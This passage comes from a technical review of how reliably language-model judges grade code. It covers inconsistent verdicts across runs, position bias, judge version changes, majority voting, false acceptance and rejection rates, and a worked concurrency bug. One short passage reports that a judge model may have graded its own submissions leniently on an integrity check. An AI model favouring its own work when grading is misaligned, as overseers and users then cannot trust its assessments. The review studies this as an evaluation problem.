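Flips account for only part of Qwen3-4B's errors. When two runs disagree on a pairwise comparison with one right answer, exactly one is wrong. Qwen3-4B disagreed with itself on 16.4% of the solution-writing pairs, which contributes 8.2 percentage points to its 28.5% error rate. If the disagreement and error rates describe the same pairs, it chose the wrong answer both times on about 20% of them, and about 70% of its errors would recur on a second run.

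A judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When a note praised the first candidate's confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's agreement with itself on solution-writing pairs rose from 58.6% to 86.1%, while its accuracy stayed close to chance. Under that note, it chose the first candidate 92% of the time. A program that ignored the code and randomly chose the first candidate at the same rate would agree with itself on about 85% of pairs, so the preference for the first candidate alone explains nearly all of the judge's consistency.

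*Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two simple judging methods with an agentic one. Each method used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the same Java, Python and C++ programs five times, on a scale from 0 (rewriting is easier than fixing) to 5 (ready for production). ICE-Score prompts the model once with a list of evaluation steps. CodeJudge asks first for a list of faults and then for a score. CodeVisionary, the agentic method, gathers information with up to 20 tool calls, then has several model judges discuss the program and score it.

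The researchers measured agreement between the five runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but can also handle graded scores and more than two runs. Alpha was 0.87 for ICE-Score, 0.74 for CodeJudge and 0.52 for CodeVisionary, the agentic method. Wang and colleagues attribute CodeVisionary's lower agreement to randomness that accumulates over the planning and tool calls. That is plausible, but CodeVisionary also differs from the other two in its discussion among judges, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two features. It also covers only one agentic method and one model.

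Results for the whole set of programs varied much less between runs. Wang and colleagues correlated each run's ranking of the programs with the ranking by reference scores. Over the five runs, this correlation had a standard deviation of 0.024 for ICE-Score, 0.014 for CodeJudge and 0.017 for CodeVisionary. Individual scores from CodeVisionary, the agentic method, were far less consistent than those from ICE-Score, the simplest method, but its overall result varied no more, because errors in opposite directions cancel over many programs. An inconsistent judge is therefore less of a problem for a benchmark than for a student who has a single program graded. CodeJudge's scores were consistent across runs, but their agreement with the reference scores was worse than chance, so consistency does not indicate accuracy here either.

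### Larger repeat tests, mostly outside code

The code studies tested small or inexpensive models. Ayyagari tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models, running each ten times per item at temperature zero, but on general chat requests rather than a code benchmark. On two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 requests) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 requests), the judge compared an answer from each of ten models with a fixed reference answer. The answers stayed the same between runs.

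Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on an average of 4.9% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, counting a change from a win to a tie as a disagreement. The judge gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the comparisons, so all the disagreement came from the other 12.5%, where any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Fewer runs would have found fewer of these unstable comparisons, so the 12.5% figure can be compared only with figures from other studies that used ten runs.

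The judges varied widely in consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on only 0.13% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 5.2%. Sonnet's rate rose to 9.7% on AlpacaEval 2. Ayyagari ran all four judges on one cloud platform and could not tell how much of the difference came from the models rather than from how the platform served them. Still, the smallest Claude model was the most consistent, so a team cannot assume that a more capable judge will change its verdict less often.

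The effect on rankings also depended on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in the top five on every run. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the set of models in the top three on Arena-Hard changed in more than half of the comparisons between runs.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used fewer tasks and many more repetitions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks, only three of which involved coding, at a temperature of 1. The flip rate, defined as the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. This rate isn't directly comparable with Ayyagari's figures. If a judge splits 80 to 20 on an item, 20% of its runs differ from the majority, but two runs picked at random disagree 32% of the time.

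Here too, a minority of items produced most of the instability. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but about 28% of tasks had a rate above 20%. One reasoning task reached 56%; a rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. On the three coding tasks, the flip rate averaged 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini. This sample is too small to establish that code is harder to judge consistently, particularly since Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality.

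The requests in this experiment were not identical either, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. Some of the flips may therefore reflect sensitivity to order. At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical and batching effects. If the shuffling continued in those runs, order could also explain these flips. A judge that always favoured the first answer would have a flip rate of around 50% even without numerical noise, and GPT-4.1-mini's rate was exactly 50% on one task.

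The same judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The scores for a single answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. So if each answer is scored once and they get an 8 and a 9, that is weak evidence that the answer with the 9 is better.

### Judge replacement and version pinning

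The flips above all occur with an unchanged judge. Scores can also shift because the provider now serves a different model under the same name, and repeated runs on one afternoon won't reveal this.

A request to a provider can name a model by a dated snapshot, such as `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001`, which refers to one fixed version, or by an alias, which refers to whatever version the provider currently serves under that name. When the provider switches the alias to a new version, requests still work and the team's logs show the same name as before. If the new version grades more harshly, scores fall and the team may conclude that its code-writing model has got worse.

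Despite the paper's title, Ayyagari used aliases in the main experiment, but checked that the version the platform reported for each judge did not change. This check serves the same purpose as a dated name if someone records the version with every verdict.

The experiment also shows how much judge versions can differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same stored answers on MT-Bench, a set of general questions scored from 1 to 10. The older judge gave an average score of 8.33, and the newer one gave 7.64. On Arena-Hard, the two versions ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.78 between the versions, compared with an average of 0.90 between runs of Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 between runs of Sonnet 4.6. An upgrade thus typically changed the ranking more than a rerun did, although the worst pair of runs from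 a single judge scored only 0.69. The disagreement between runs also fell from 5.2% to 3.6%, so a team has to measure its judge's noise again after every upgrade.

Averaging over many solutions reduces the effect of random flips but doesn't correct a drop like the one from 8.33 to 7.64, because the new judge is harsher overall. A team can tell a change in the judge from a change in the code by regrading a fixed set of old solutions. If their average score falls by more than the usual noise, the judge has changed.

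Pinning a model version works only while the provider offers that version. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one was retired from the platform during the study. Anyone tracking scores over years will eventually have to change judges, and will need to grade some solutions with both the old and new judges while the old one is still available.

The prompt needs the same treatment as the model. Yagubyan tried two prompts with the same meaning on ten tasks with both judges, and the majority verdict differed in 5 of the 20 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since each majority came from just 20 runs, and verdicts on these items often varied from run to run. But if scores change after a team rewords its prompt, the team cannot assume that the code caused the change.

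### How far a pass rate moves by chance

Suppose a judge grades 100 solutions. It always accepts 50 and always rejects 30. The other 20 are borderline, and it accepts each one half the time, independently of the rest, so it accepts 60 solutions on average.

Two runs disagree on a borderline solution half the time, so they disagree on 10 solutions on average. The number accepted varies much less, because some solutions change from accepted to rejected while others change the opposite way. If $p_i$ is the chance that the judge accepts solution $i$, the standard deviation of the number accepted is

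$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The 80 fixed solutions add nothing to the variance and the 20 borderline ones add 0.25 each, so the number of passes has a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, or 2.2 percentage points on the pass rate for 100 solutions. About 95% of runs on the same code give a pass rate between 56% and 64%.

Comparing two systems increases the noise. If each has 20 borderline solutions like these, the difference between their pass rates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5+5} \approx 3.2$ points. Two systems that the judge would rate equally on average will differ by 3 points or more in 43% of comparisons. A 3-point improvement on 100 solutions, each graded once, is therefore poor evidence of progress.

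Two grading runs are enough to estimate $\sigma$, even though the individual probabilities $p_i$ are unknown in practice. The expected number of disagreements between the runs is $D = \sum_i 2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is twice the variance, so $\sigma = \sqrt{D/2}$. A team that grades its solutions twice and counts 10 disagreements can estimate $\sigma$ as $\sqrt{10/2} \approx 2.2$. The number of disagreements also varies by chance, so the estimate is rough for small sets.

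The choice of tasks usually adds more uncertainty than the judge does. A different set of 100 similar tasks would contain more easy ones or more hard ones, which would change the pass rate. With an average pass rate of 60%, the choice of tasks and the judge's flips together give a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. Removing the flips completely would lower it only to 4.4. Ayyagari found the same on Arena-Hard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate reliably. A judge that never flipped would have left all six unresolved, because the main limit was the number of requests.

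Grading 200 different solutions once is therefore better than grading 100 solutions twice for estimating a system's overall pass rate. The first reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 4.9 to about 3.5 points, and the second only to 4.6. Repetition is more useful when two systems attempt the same tasks, because differences in difficulty then partly cancel but the judge's changes of verdict do not. Only repetition helps when a single verdict matters, such as whether to merge a particular patch.

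### Majority voting

Running the judge three times and taking the majority verdict helps when the judge is usually right about a solution. If each run has an independent chance $p$ of being correct, the majority is correct when all three runs are correct or exactly two are:

$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Taking the majority verdict from three independent runs raises an 80% chance of a correct verdict to 89.6%, but it lowers a 30% chance to 21.6% because the wrong verdict usually gets the most votes. If a judge rejects the faulty function `transfer` on only 30% of runs, a majority vote makes the function more likely to be accepted.

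| Chance that one run is correct (%) | Majority of 3 correct (%) | Majority of 11 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 89.6 | 98.8 |
| 60 | 64.8 | 75.3 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 21.6 | 7.8 |

The two effects can offset each other. If a judge has an 80% chance of being right on each solution in one half of a batch and a 30% chance on each in the other half, its accuracy from single runs is 55%. Taking the majority verdict of 11 runs lowers accuracy slightly, to 53%, but cuts the share of solutions that get different verdicts when the whole procedure is repeated from 37% to 8%. Someone who looked only at repeatability would think that the judge had improved a great deal.

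The same caveat applies to Yagubyan's recommendations on voting. The paper reports that a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, rising to about 90% with three runs and 95% with 11. The less stable tasks needed 15 runs to reach 90%. These figures measure how quickly repeated runs converge on the judge's own most common verdict. The paper also calls departures from the majority incorrect, but it has no reference labels for the tasks, and on an item that the judge usually gets wrong, the departures are the correct verdicts.

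At temperature zero, extra runs may also add less than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes the runs are independent. If a provider answers a repeated request with a stored response, that run repeats an earlier vote.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, and averaged its answers to each rubric question over four runs. The judge graded 135 follow-up science papers written by AI agents, together with the agents' code and execution logs. Code was therefore only part of the material, and the questions included whether the numbers in a paper could be traced to the logs. Consistent answers are especially valuable here because a submission fails if it misses any single requirement. With 30 questions and a 2% chance of a mistaken failure on each, a flawless submission would pass only 55% of the time.

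Four runs cannot remove a preference that the judge has on every run. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine models whose work was graded, and its own submissions did best on the integrity check, which looks for fabricated or unverifiable claims. It passed on 11 of 15 submissions, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and none for the other six models. GPT-6 Astra may have done the most honest work, or it may have graded its own work more leniently. Grading by a different model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, or by the scientists who set the problems can help tell these explanations apart.

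## Judges tested on code known to be right or wrong

Judges also make mistakes about code when nobody is trying to sway them. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as judges of code and found that even the best struggled. Other studies that describe the errors in more detail appear to disagree about whether judges are too lenient or too harsh.

### Choosing the correct solution from a pair

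Jiang and colleagues built CodeJudgeBench from 1,055 programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. They had language models attempt each problem several times, ran the problem's tests on every attempt, and counted an attempt as correct only if it passed all of them. They then paired a randomly chosen correct attempt with a randomly chosen wrong one, dropping problems that a model always solved or never solved.

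They built the other two tasks similarly. For code repair, the models received a failed attempt with its error message, and tests separated working fixes from failed ones. For unit tests, the models predicted the output for a given input, and the researchers compared each prediction with the known output. The wrong answers are therefore real mistakes by strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

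The table gives accuracy for seven of the 26 judges, averaged over both orders of the candidates. The figures come from the paper's 2025 preprint; Jiang and colleagues published the final version at the ACL conference in July 2026.

| Judge | Writing a solution (%) | Repairing a solution (%) | Writing a unit test (%) | Writing a solution, hard pairs only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 62.2 |
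| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 56.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 43.9 |
| Prometheus-14B | 59.1 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 43.4 |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 42.9 |

The first four judges are reasoning models, which write out a long analysis before they answer, and the last three are not. Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B on all three tasks, although Self-Taught-70B is almost nine times as large and had special training for judging. Reasoning seems to matter more than size or special training, but the models also differ in age and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

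Accuracy on the hard pairs is low partly because the researchers selected pairs that the strongest judges got wrong. That doesn't fully explain the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Self-Taught-70B, which were probably too weak to help define the category. They scored 43.9% and 42.9% on the 829 hard pairs, too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be bad luck. Models of quite different kinds apparently prefer the same wrong solutions, so a second judge may repeat the first one's mistakes. Some pairs may also be classed as hard only because weak tests mislabeled them.

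Someone deciding whether to merge a patch usually has only one candidate, and judges do worse without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues asked ten judges to score each solution separately from 1 to 5. In about half of the pairs, the correct and the wrong solution got the same score. QwQ-32B scored the correct solution higher in 46.1% of pairs, scored the wrong one higher in 7.3%, and tied them in the rest. Breaking the ties at random would give it 69.4% accuracy, compared with 76.9% when it saw both solutions together.

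Accuracy also depends heavily on which model wrote the code. In another test, a judge succeeded only if it preferred a correct solution to every wrong one among five attempts by the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 81.9% of cases on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions but only 42.5% on its own. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate also fell between the same two sets, from 73.5% to 44.3%, so Gemini's difficulty with its own code can't fully explain the drop. Stronger models probably make subtler mistakes, or make them on harder problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro is nearly perfect on JudgeBench, an older benchmark with candidates from GPT-4o. High accuracy on older models' mistakes is therefore poor evidence that a judge can catch those of current models.

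### Programs damaged on purpose

Wang and colleagues, whose repeated-run experiment compared simple judges with an agentic one, made their wrong programs by damaging correct ones. They wrote 45 rules for changing a program and set a maximum score for each. For example, the maximum is 4 out of 5 for replacing descriptive variable names with single letters, 2 for introducing an off-by-one error, and 1 for removing essential input validation. A language model applied one or more rules to each program, and the researchers ran the tests to confirm whether the result still worked. A programmer then compared each version with the original and set the final score. For programs worth 0, the researchers paired working code with an unrelated task.

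The benchmark contains 1,962 programs spread almost evenly over six scores. A score of 3 or more means the program works, so the benchmark separates bugs from poor style. Two other programmers rescored 196 programs, and Cohen's kappa was 0.967.

The judges scored these programs too low. For programs with a nonzero reference score, the reference average was 2.94, while the judges' averages ranged from 1.39 to 2.36, depending on the model and prompting method. Wang and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful encourages them to report defects, but the experiment doesn't test this. A low average also doesn't prove that judges reject working programs, since giving a broken program 1 instead of 2 would lower the average too.

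A separate analysis measured how well the scores distinguished working programs from broken ones. It used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The simplest method, ICE-Score, reached 0.35 to 0.40. If half of the programs work and a judge makes both kinds of error equally often, a coefficient of 0.40 means the judge misclassifies 30% of each group. Judges are probably worse than this at finding bugs, because the broken group includes programs written for a different task, which are easy to recognise. CodeVisionary, the agentic method, which can run the code, improved on ICE-Score by 17% with one model and 21% with the other.

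### Too lenient or too harsh?

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus* that judges accepted almost all the feedback they were shown. They asked 14 models to write feedback to help high-school students fix 366 incorrect Python programs the students had written, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, almost 6,000 items. The experts marked 453 items (7.6%) as invalid, 362 because they gave incorrect advice and 91 because they referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

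Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid items but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid items (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). Because so few items were invalid, a judge that accepts 96% of the valid ones and rejects 25% of the invalid ones still agrees with the experts 90.6% of the time.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found the opposite. They took more than 700 tasks from three sets of short programming problems (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and paired a correct solution to each with a buggy one. Five models judged every solution under three prompts. The shortest prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, the next also asked for a brief explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no. The table shows the results for HumanEval.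 Each cell gives the percentage of correct solutions the judge rejected, followed by the percentage of buggy ones it accepted.

| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |
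| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |

The longest prompt caused more false rejections than the shortest for all five models on all three problem sets. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on MBPP rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, reducing false rejections in six of the 15 combinations of model and problem set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP solutions even when the prompt asked only for a verdict.

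The wording of the longer prompts, rather than any extra reasoning, must have led the models to reject more correct code, because every prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation. A prompt that says what to do after a "no" but not after a "yes" may suggest that the code has a defect. The experiment doesn't show whether writing an analysis before the verdict would have increased or reduced false rejections.

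Jin and Chen also sorted the model's explanations for 4,190 false rejections by the type of fault alleged. In 48.2% of cases this was a general logic error, often with no example of an input on which the code would fail. Another 14.1% of explanations relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task description, 13.2% alleged a boundary error, such as `<` instead of `<=`, and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of these objections may be fair, because the study treats the benchmark's own solution as correct even where the task description is ambiguous.

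The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Jain and colleagues | Jin and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge assesses | Feedback on a program that is known to be wrong | A short function |
| Source of the wrong items | Mistakes that models made while giving feedback | Known bugs in otherwise correct code |
| Source of the labels | Human experts | The benchmarks' correct and buggy versions |
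| Share of valid or correct items | About 92% | 50% |
| Judges | 14 models, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Answer requested | A label for each item of feedback | Yes or no, sometimes with an explanation and a fix |
| Valid or correct items rejected | Under 4% for most judges | 22.5% to 91.9% |
| Invalid or wrong items accepted | Over 75% for most judges | 0% to 40% |

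The difference most likely arises because one study asked judges about code and the other asked about feedback on code. Invalid feedback usually alleges a fault that isn't there or proposes a fix that doesn't work. A model that readily believes code is faulty will agree with such feedback and will also reject correct code, so a single tendency could appear as leniency in one study and harshness in the other. The choice of models can't explain the difference, since GPT-4o was a judge in both studies. The share of correct items can't explain it either, because each rate is calculated within one group. Researchers could test for a single tendency by showing a judge correct programs with invented criticisms and asking about the program in one trial and the criticism in another.

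This can't be the only factor, because results also vary widely among studies in which the judge assesses code. In the experiment with edited contest programs, GPT-4o accepted 36.9% of the incorrect Python programs when they had no comments, compared with 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval solutions here. The two experiments used different prompts and different kinds of bugs. The contest programs were real submissions that the programmers presumably believed were correct, whereas most of the HumanEval bugs are small planted faults. A false acceptance rate from planted bugs may therefore greatly understate how often a judge will accept real mistakes.

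### Two university exams

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human graders, who also disagree with each other. It used a computer vision exam taken by 570 students and a machine learning exam taken by 1,038. Two people had marked each submission independently. The models received the student's code, the question, a reference solution, marking guidelines and a rubric, and awarded partial credit.

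On the computer vision exam, which was worth 35 points, the two human graders differed by an average of 2.61 points. The best model, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of their marks by 1.64 points. This comparison favours the model, because averaging two marks cancels some of the graders' errors. But if all graders make independent errors of similar size, a third human would differ from that average by about 2.26 points, which is still more than the model did. Habibullah and colleagues made a similar correction with a direct statistical test. In that test, three setups, all using Gemini models, did better than a human grader, and three others did about as well as one. Claude Opus 5 did worse than a human on this exam, differing from the graders' average by 3.54 points.

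These results came from a neutral prompt that told the model to be "strict but fair". The researchers then replaced that line with three sentences that called the model a harsh teaching assistant, told it to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and ruled out partial credit for a task that doesn't run correctly. With the new prompt, 14 of the 17 open models tested had an average error of at least 8 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave practically every student zero, although the average human mark was about 26.

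A harsher instruction should lower marks, so some of the increase in error comes from the models following it, but it didn't require zero marks for good work. To find the cause, Habibullah and colleagues changed one part of the instruction at a time. Replacing "harsh" with "fair" made little difference while the other two sentences remained. The ban on partial credit alone made Llama and Mistral stop grading. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions that scored zero had explanations that listed partial credit, contradicting the mark.

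Commercial models held up better. GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.86 to 2.75, which is still close to the difference between two humans.

The same instruction made ten of the open models less accurate and seven more accurate on the machine learning exam, where the maximum was about 65 points and the human graders differed by 5.13. Under the neutral prompt, most models had given this exam marks that were too high, and the largest model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had awarded 9.5 points too many on average. The harsh instruction offset some of this excess, so a prompt that makes a judge more accurate on one exam can make it less accurate on another.

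The best model for one exam may not be the best for another either. Across the 17 open models, accuracy on the two exams was practically uncorrelated. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the least accurate on computer vision and statistically tied for the most accurate on machine learning. A department that wants to use a model grader would need to compare the model's marks with human marks on its own exam, with the exact prompt it plans to use.

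### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of correct solutions and 75% of wrong ones, roughly the rates that Jain and colleagues found for feedback. If a model writes 1,000 solutions to difficult problems and 300 are correct, the judge accepts 288 of the correct solutions and 525 of the 700 wrong ones. It accepts 81% of all the solutions, but only 35% of those it accepts are correct.

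In general, if a judge accepts a share $a$ of correct solutions and a share $b$ of wrong ones, and a share $\pi$ of the pool is correct, then

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{a\pi}{a\pi + b(1-\pi)}$$

The next table compares this lenient judge with a harsh one that rejects 26.2% of correct solutions and accepts 2.4% of wrong ones, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on HumanEval with the shortest prompt. Each row describes 1,000 solutions.

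| Judge | Correct solutions in the pool | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 300 | 288 | 12 | 525 | 35 |
| Lenient | 900 | 864 | 36 | 75 | 92 |
| Harsh | 300 | 221 | 79 | 17 | 93 |
| Harsh | 900 | 664 | 236 | 2 | over 99 |

In the weaker pool, an acceptance from the lenient judge raises the chance that a solution is correct only from 30% to 35%. Its rejections are more informative, since 94% of the 187 solutions it rejects are wrong. In the stronger pool, the harsh judge's acceptances are reliable, but 71% of the solutions it rejects are correct. A team that sent every solution this judge rejected back for repair would spend most of that effort on code that already works, and might introduce new bugs.

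### Judges compared with checks that run the program

The false acceptance rate can be high even when few of the accepted answers are wrong. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026), for example, models wrote programs that simulate processes such as loan applications. The programs then answered what-if questions, such as when an application would be finished if one worker were absent. The reference answers came from separately written simulators that the researchers had checked. Programs by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 6,352 answers, of which 277 (4.4%) were wrong.

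Claude Haiku 5.5 judged these programs by reading the code, and each verdict covered all the questions about one set of records. It accepted 160 of the 277 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 58%, and rejected about 23% of the correct answers. Only 3.3% of the answers it accepted were wrong, because most of the answers it judged were correct.

The same researchers built an alternative, Vouch, which runs the program before deciding whether to trust an answer. It checks that the program reproduces the recorded history, then changes an input and checks that the output changes as the rules of the process require. Six programs reproduced the history of a loan process perfectly but ignored any change to the probabilities that decide an application's route. When they were run with new probabilities to predict when one application would finish, all six gave the recorded time of 47,253 seconds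 instead of 207,014. Vouch changed the probabilities, found that another application kept its old route when it should have taken a new one, and rejected the answer. Overall, Vouch accepted 5 of the 277 wrong answers and rejected 7% of the correct ones.

A judge does better when it is given the question and the proposed answer. The next table gives each judge's own verdicts. The researchers tested most judges on only a subset of the answers because of the cost.

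| Judge | Answers judged | Accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, reads the program only | 6,352 | 76.4 | 160 |
| Haiku 5.5, reads the program and the answer | 2,028 | 85.7 | 10 |
| Haiku 5.5, can also run the program | 679 | 93.1 | 8 |
| Sonnet 5.5, reads the program and the answer | 101 | 94.1 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5, can also run the program | 32 | 87.5 | 0 |

A judge can reduce its false acceptances simply by accepting fewer answers, so Abdul-Muumin and colleagues also compared the methods at equal numbers of accepted answers. In that comparison, Haiku accepted 20 wrong answers and Vouch accepted 3 on the 2,028 answers in the second row. Being able to run the program helped the judges less than it might have, because they often didn't run it. Haiku ran it for only 41.8% of the answers, and Sonnet for 11 out of 50.

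Vouch's advantage is also narrower than the totals suggest. The researchers wrote its tests by hand for each kind of change, using the stated rules of the process. Of the 207 wrong answers that a check against the recorded history had missed, 202 came from one of the three systems that generated programs. For the other two systems, Vouch accepted as many wrong answers as the history check did. When the rules changed after a program was written, Vouch rejected every answer, although about half were correct.

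Sonnet 5.5 accepted no wrong answers. Of the 101 answers it judged by reading, it accepted 94.1%, while Vouch accepted 84.2%. This may mean that a strong judge can match a purpose-built check without running any code, but the subset contained at most four wrong answers. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers would reject all four about 24% of the time. Sonnet would have to reject at least 29 wrong answers without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 10% of wrong answers.

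## Code that looks right but breaks transaction or compatibility requirements

Most of the wrong programs in the experiments so far give a wrong answer to some particular input, so a judge could in principle find the fault by following one run of the code. Other faults depend on more than the input. A function can work when one customer uses it and fail when two use it at the same time. It can leave a database half updated if the server crashes between two writes, or repeat a payment if a client resends a request because the reply was lost. It can also do everything described in its new documentation and still break an older program that relied on its previous behavior.

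A transactional requirement is a rule that related updates must take effect together or not at all, and stay correct under concurrent requests and retries. A compatibility requirement is a rule that existing callers, data and documented behaviour must keep working after a change. Task descriptions often omit both, and the evidence that a solution breaks them may be in another file, a database's settings or a program that another team maintains. Missing context accounted for about a third of the false acceptances that Crupi and colleagues analysed, even though their judges were assessing single functions.

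### Two buyers and one lamp

This function sells one unit of an item. Here `db.execute` returns the number of rows it changed.

```python
def buy(db, item_id, buyer_id):
    """Sell one unit of an item, if any are left."""
    stock = db.fetch_value("SELECT stock FROM items WHERE id = ?", item_id)
    if stock < 1:
        raise OutOfStock(item_id)
    db.execute("UPDATE items SET stock = ? WHERE id = ?", stock - 1, item_id)
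    db.execute("INSERT INTO orders (item_id, buyer_id) VALUES (?, ?)",
               item_id, buyer_id)
```

The function reads the stock, refuses the sale if nothing is left, lowers the stock and records the order. A careful programmer might add this test, and the function passes it.

```python
def test_last_unit_sells_once(db):
    add_item(db, "lamp", stock=1)
    buy(db, "lamp", "Ana")
    with pytest.raises(OutOfStock):
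        buy(db, "lamp", "Ben")
    assert count_orders(db, "lamp") == 1
```

In the test, Ana's purchase finishes before Ben's begins, so Ben's request reads a stock of 0 and stops with an error. On a website, the two requests can overlap.

| Step | Ana's request | Ben's request | Stock | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a stock of 1 | | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | | Reads a stock of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Passes the check, writes 0 | | 0 | 0 |
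| 4 | | Passes the check, writes 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Records an order | | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | | Records an order | 0 | 2 |

There are now two orders for one lamp. Both requests read a stock of 1 and wrote back 0, so a database rule against negative stock would not catch the mistake. Nobody notices it until someone tries to pack the second order.

The database steps of the two requests can happen in 16 orders, and 12 of them result in selling the lamp twice. The test tries one of the four correct orders. Real purchases seldom overlap, since only a few milliseconds pass between the read and the write, so the fault can stay hidden for months and then appear on the first day of a sale.

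An obvious repair is to put the whole function inside a transaction, a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. If the server then crashes after lowering the stock but before recording the order, the database undoes the first change. The repaired function looks as though its author had thought about concurrency, but it can still sell the lamp twice. With the default settings of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, two transactions can both read a stock of 1 before either changes it.

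A correct version for PostgreSQL moves the check into the statement that lowers the stock.

```python
def buy(db, item_id, buyer_id, request_id):
    with db.transaction():
        new = db.execute(
            "INSERT INTO orders (request_id, item_id, buyer_id) "
            "VALUES (?, ?, ?) ON CONFLICT (request_id) DO NOTHING",
            request_id, item_id, buyer_id)
        if new == 0:
            return  # this request has already succeeded
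        sold = db.execute(
            "UPDATE items SET stock = stock - 1 WHERE id = ? AND stock >= 1",
            item_id)
        if sold == 0:
            raise OutOfStock(item_id)
```

If Ben's request reaches the update while Ana's transaction is still open, the database makes it wait. The database then checks the condition `stock >= 1` against the new stock of 0 and changes nothing. The error rolls back Ben's transaction, including his order.

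The `request_id` lets the function recognize retries. Suppose Ana's purchase succeeds but the reply never reaches her browser, so the browser sends the same request again. The second insert adds no row because the table already contains an order with that identifier, and the function returns without selling another lamp. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

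Even this version depends on code outside `buy`. If the browser creates a new identifier each time it resends a request, Ana gets two lamps, and a judge who reads only `buy` can't detect the problem.

### Direct tests of judges are scarce

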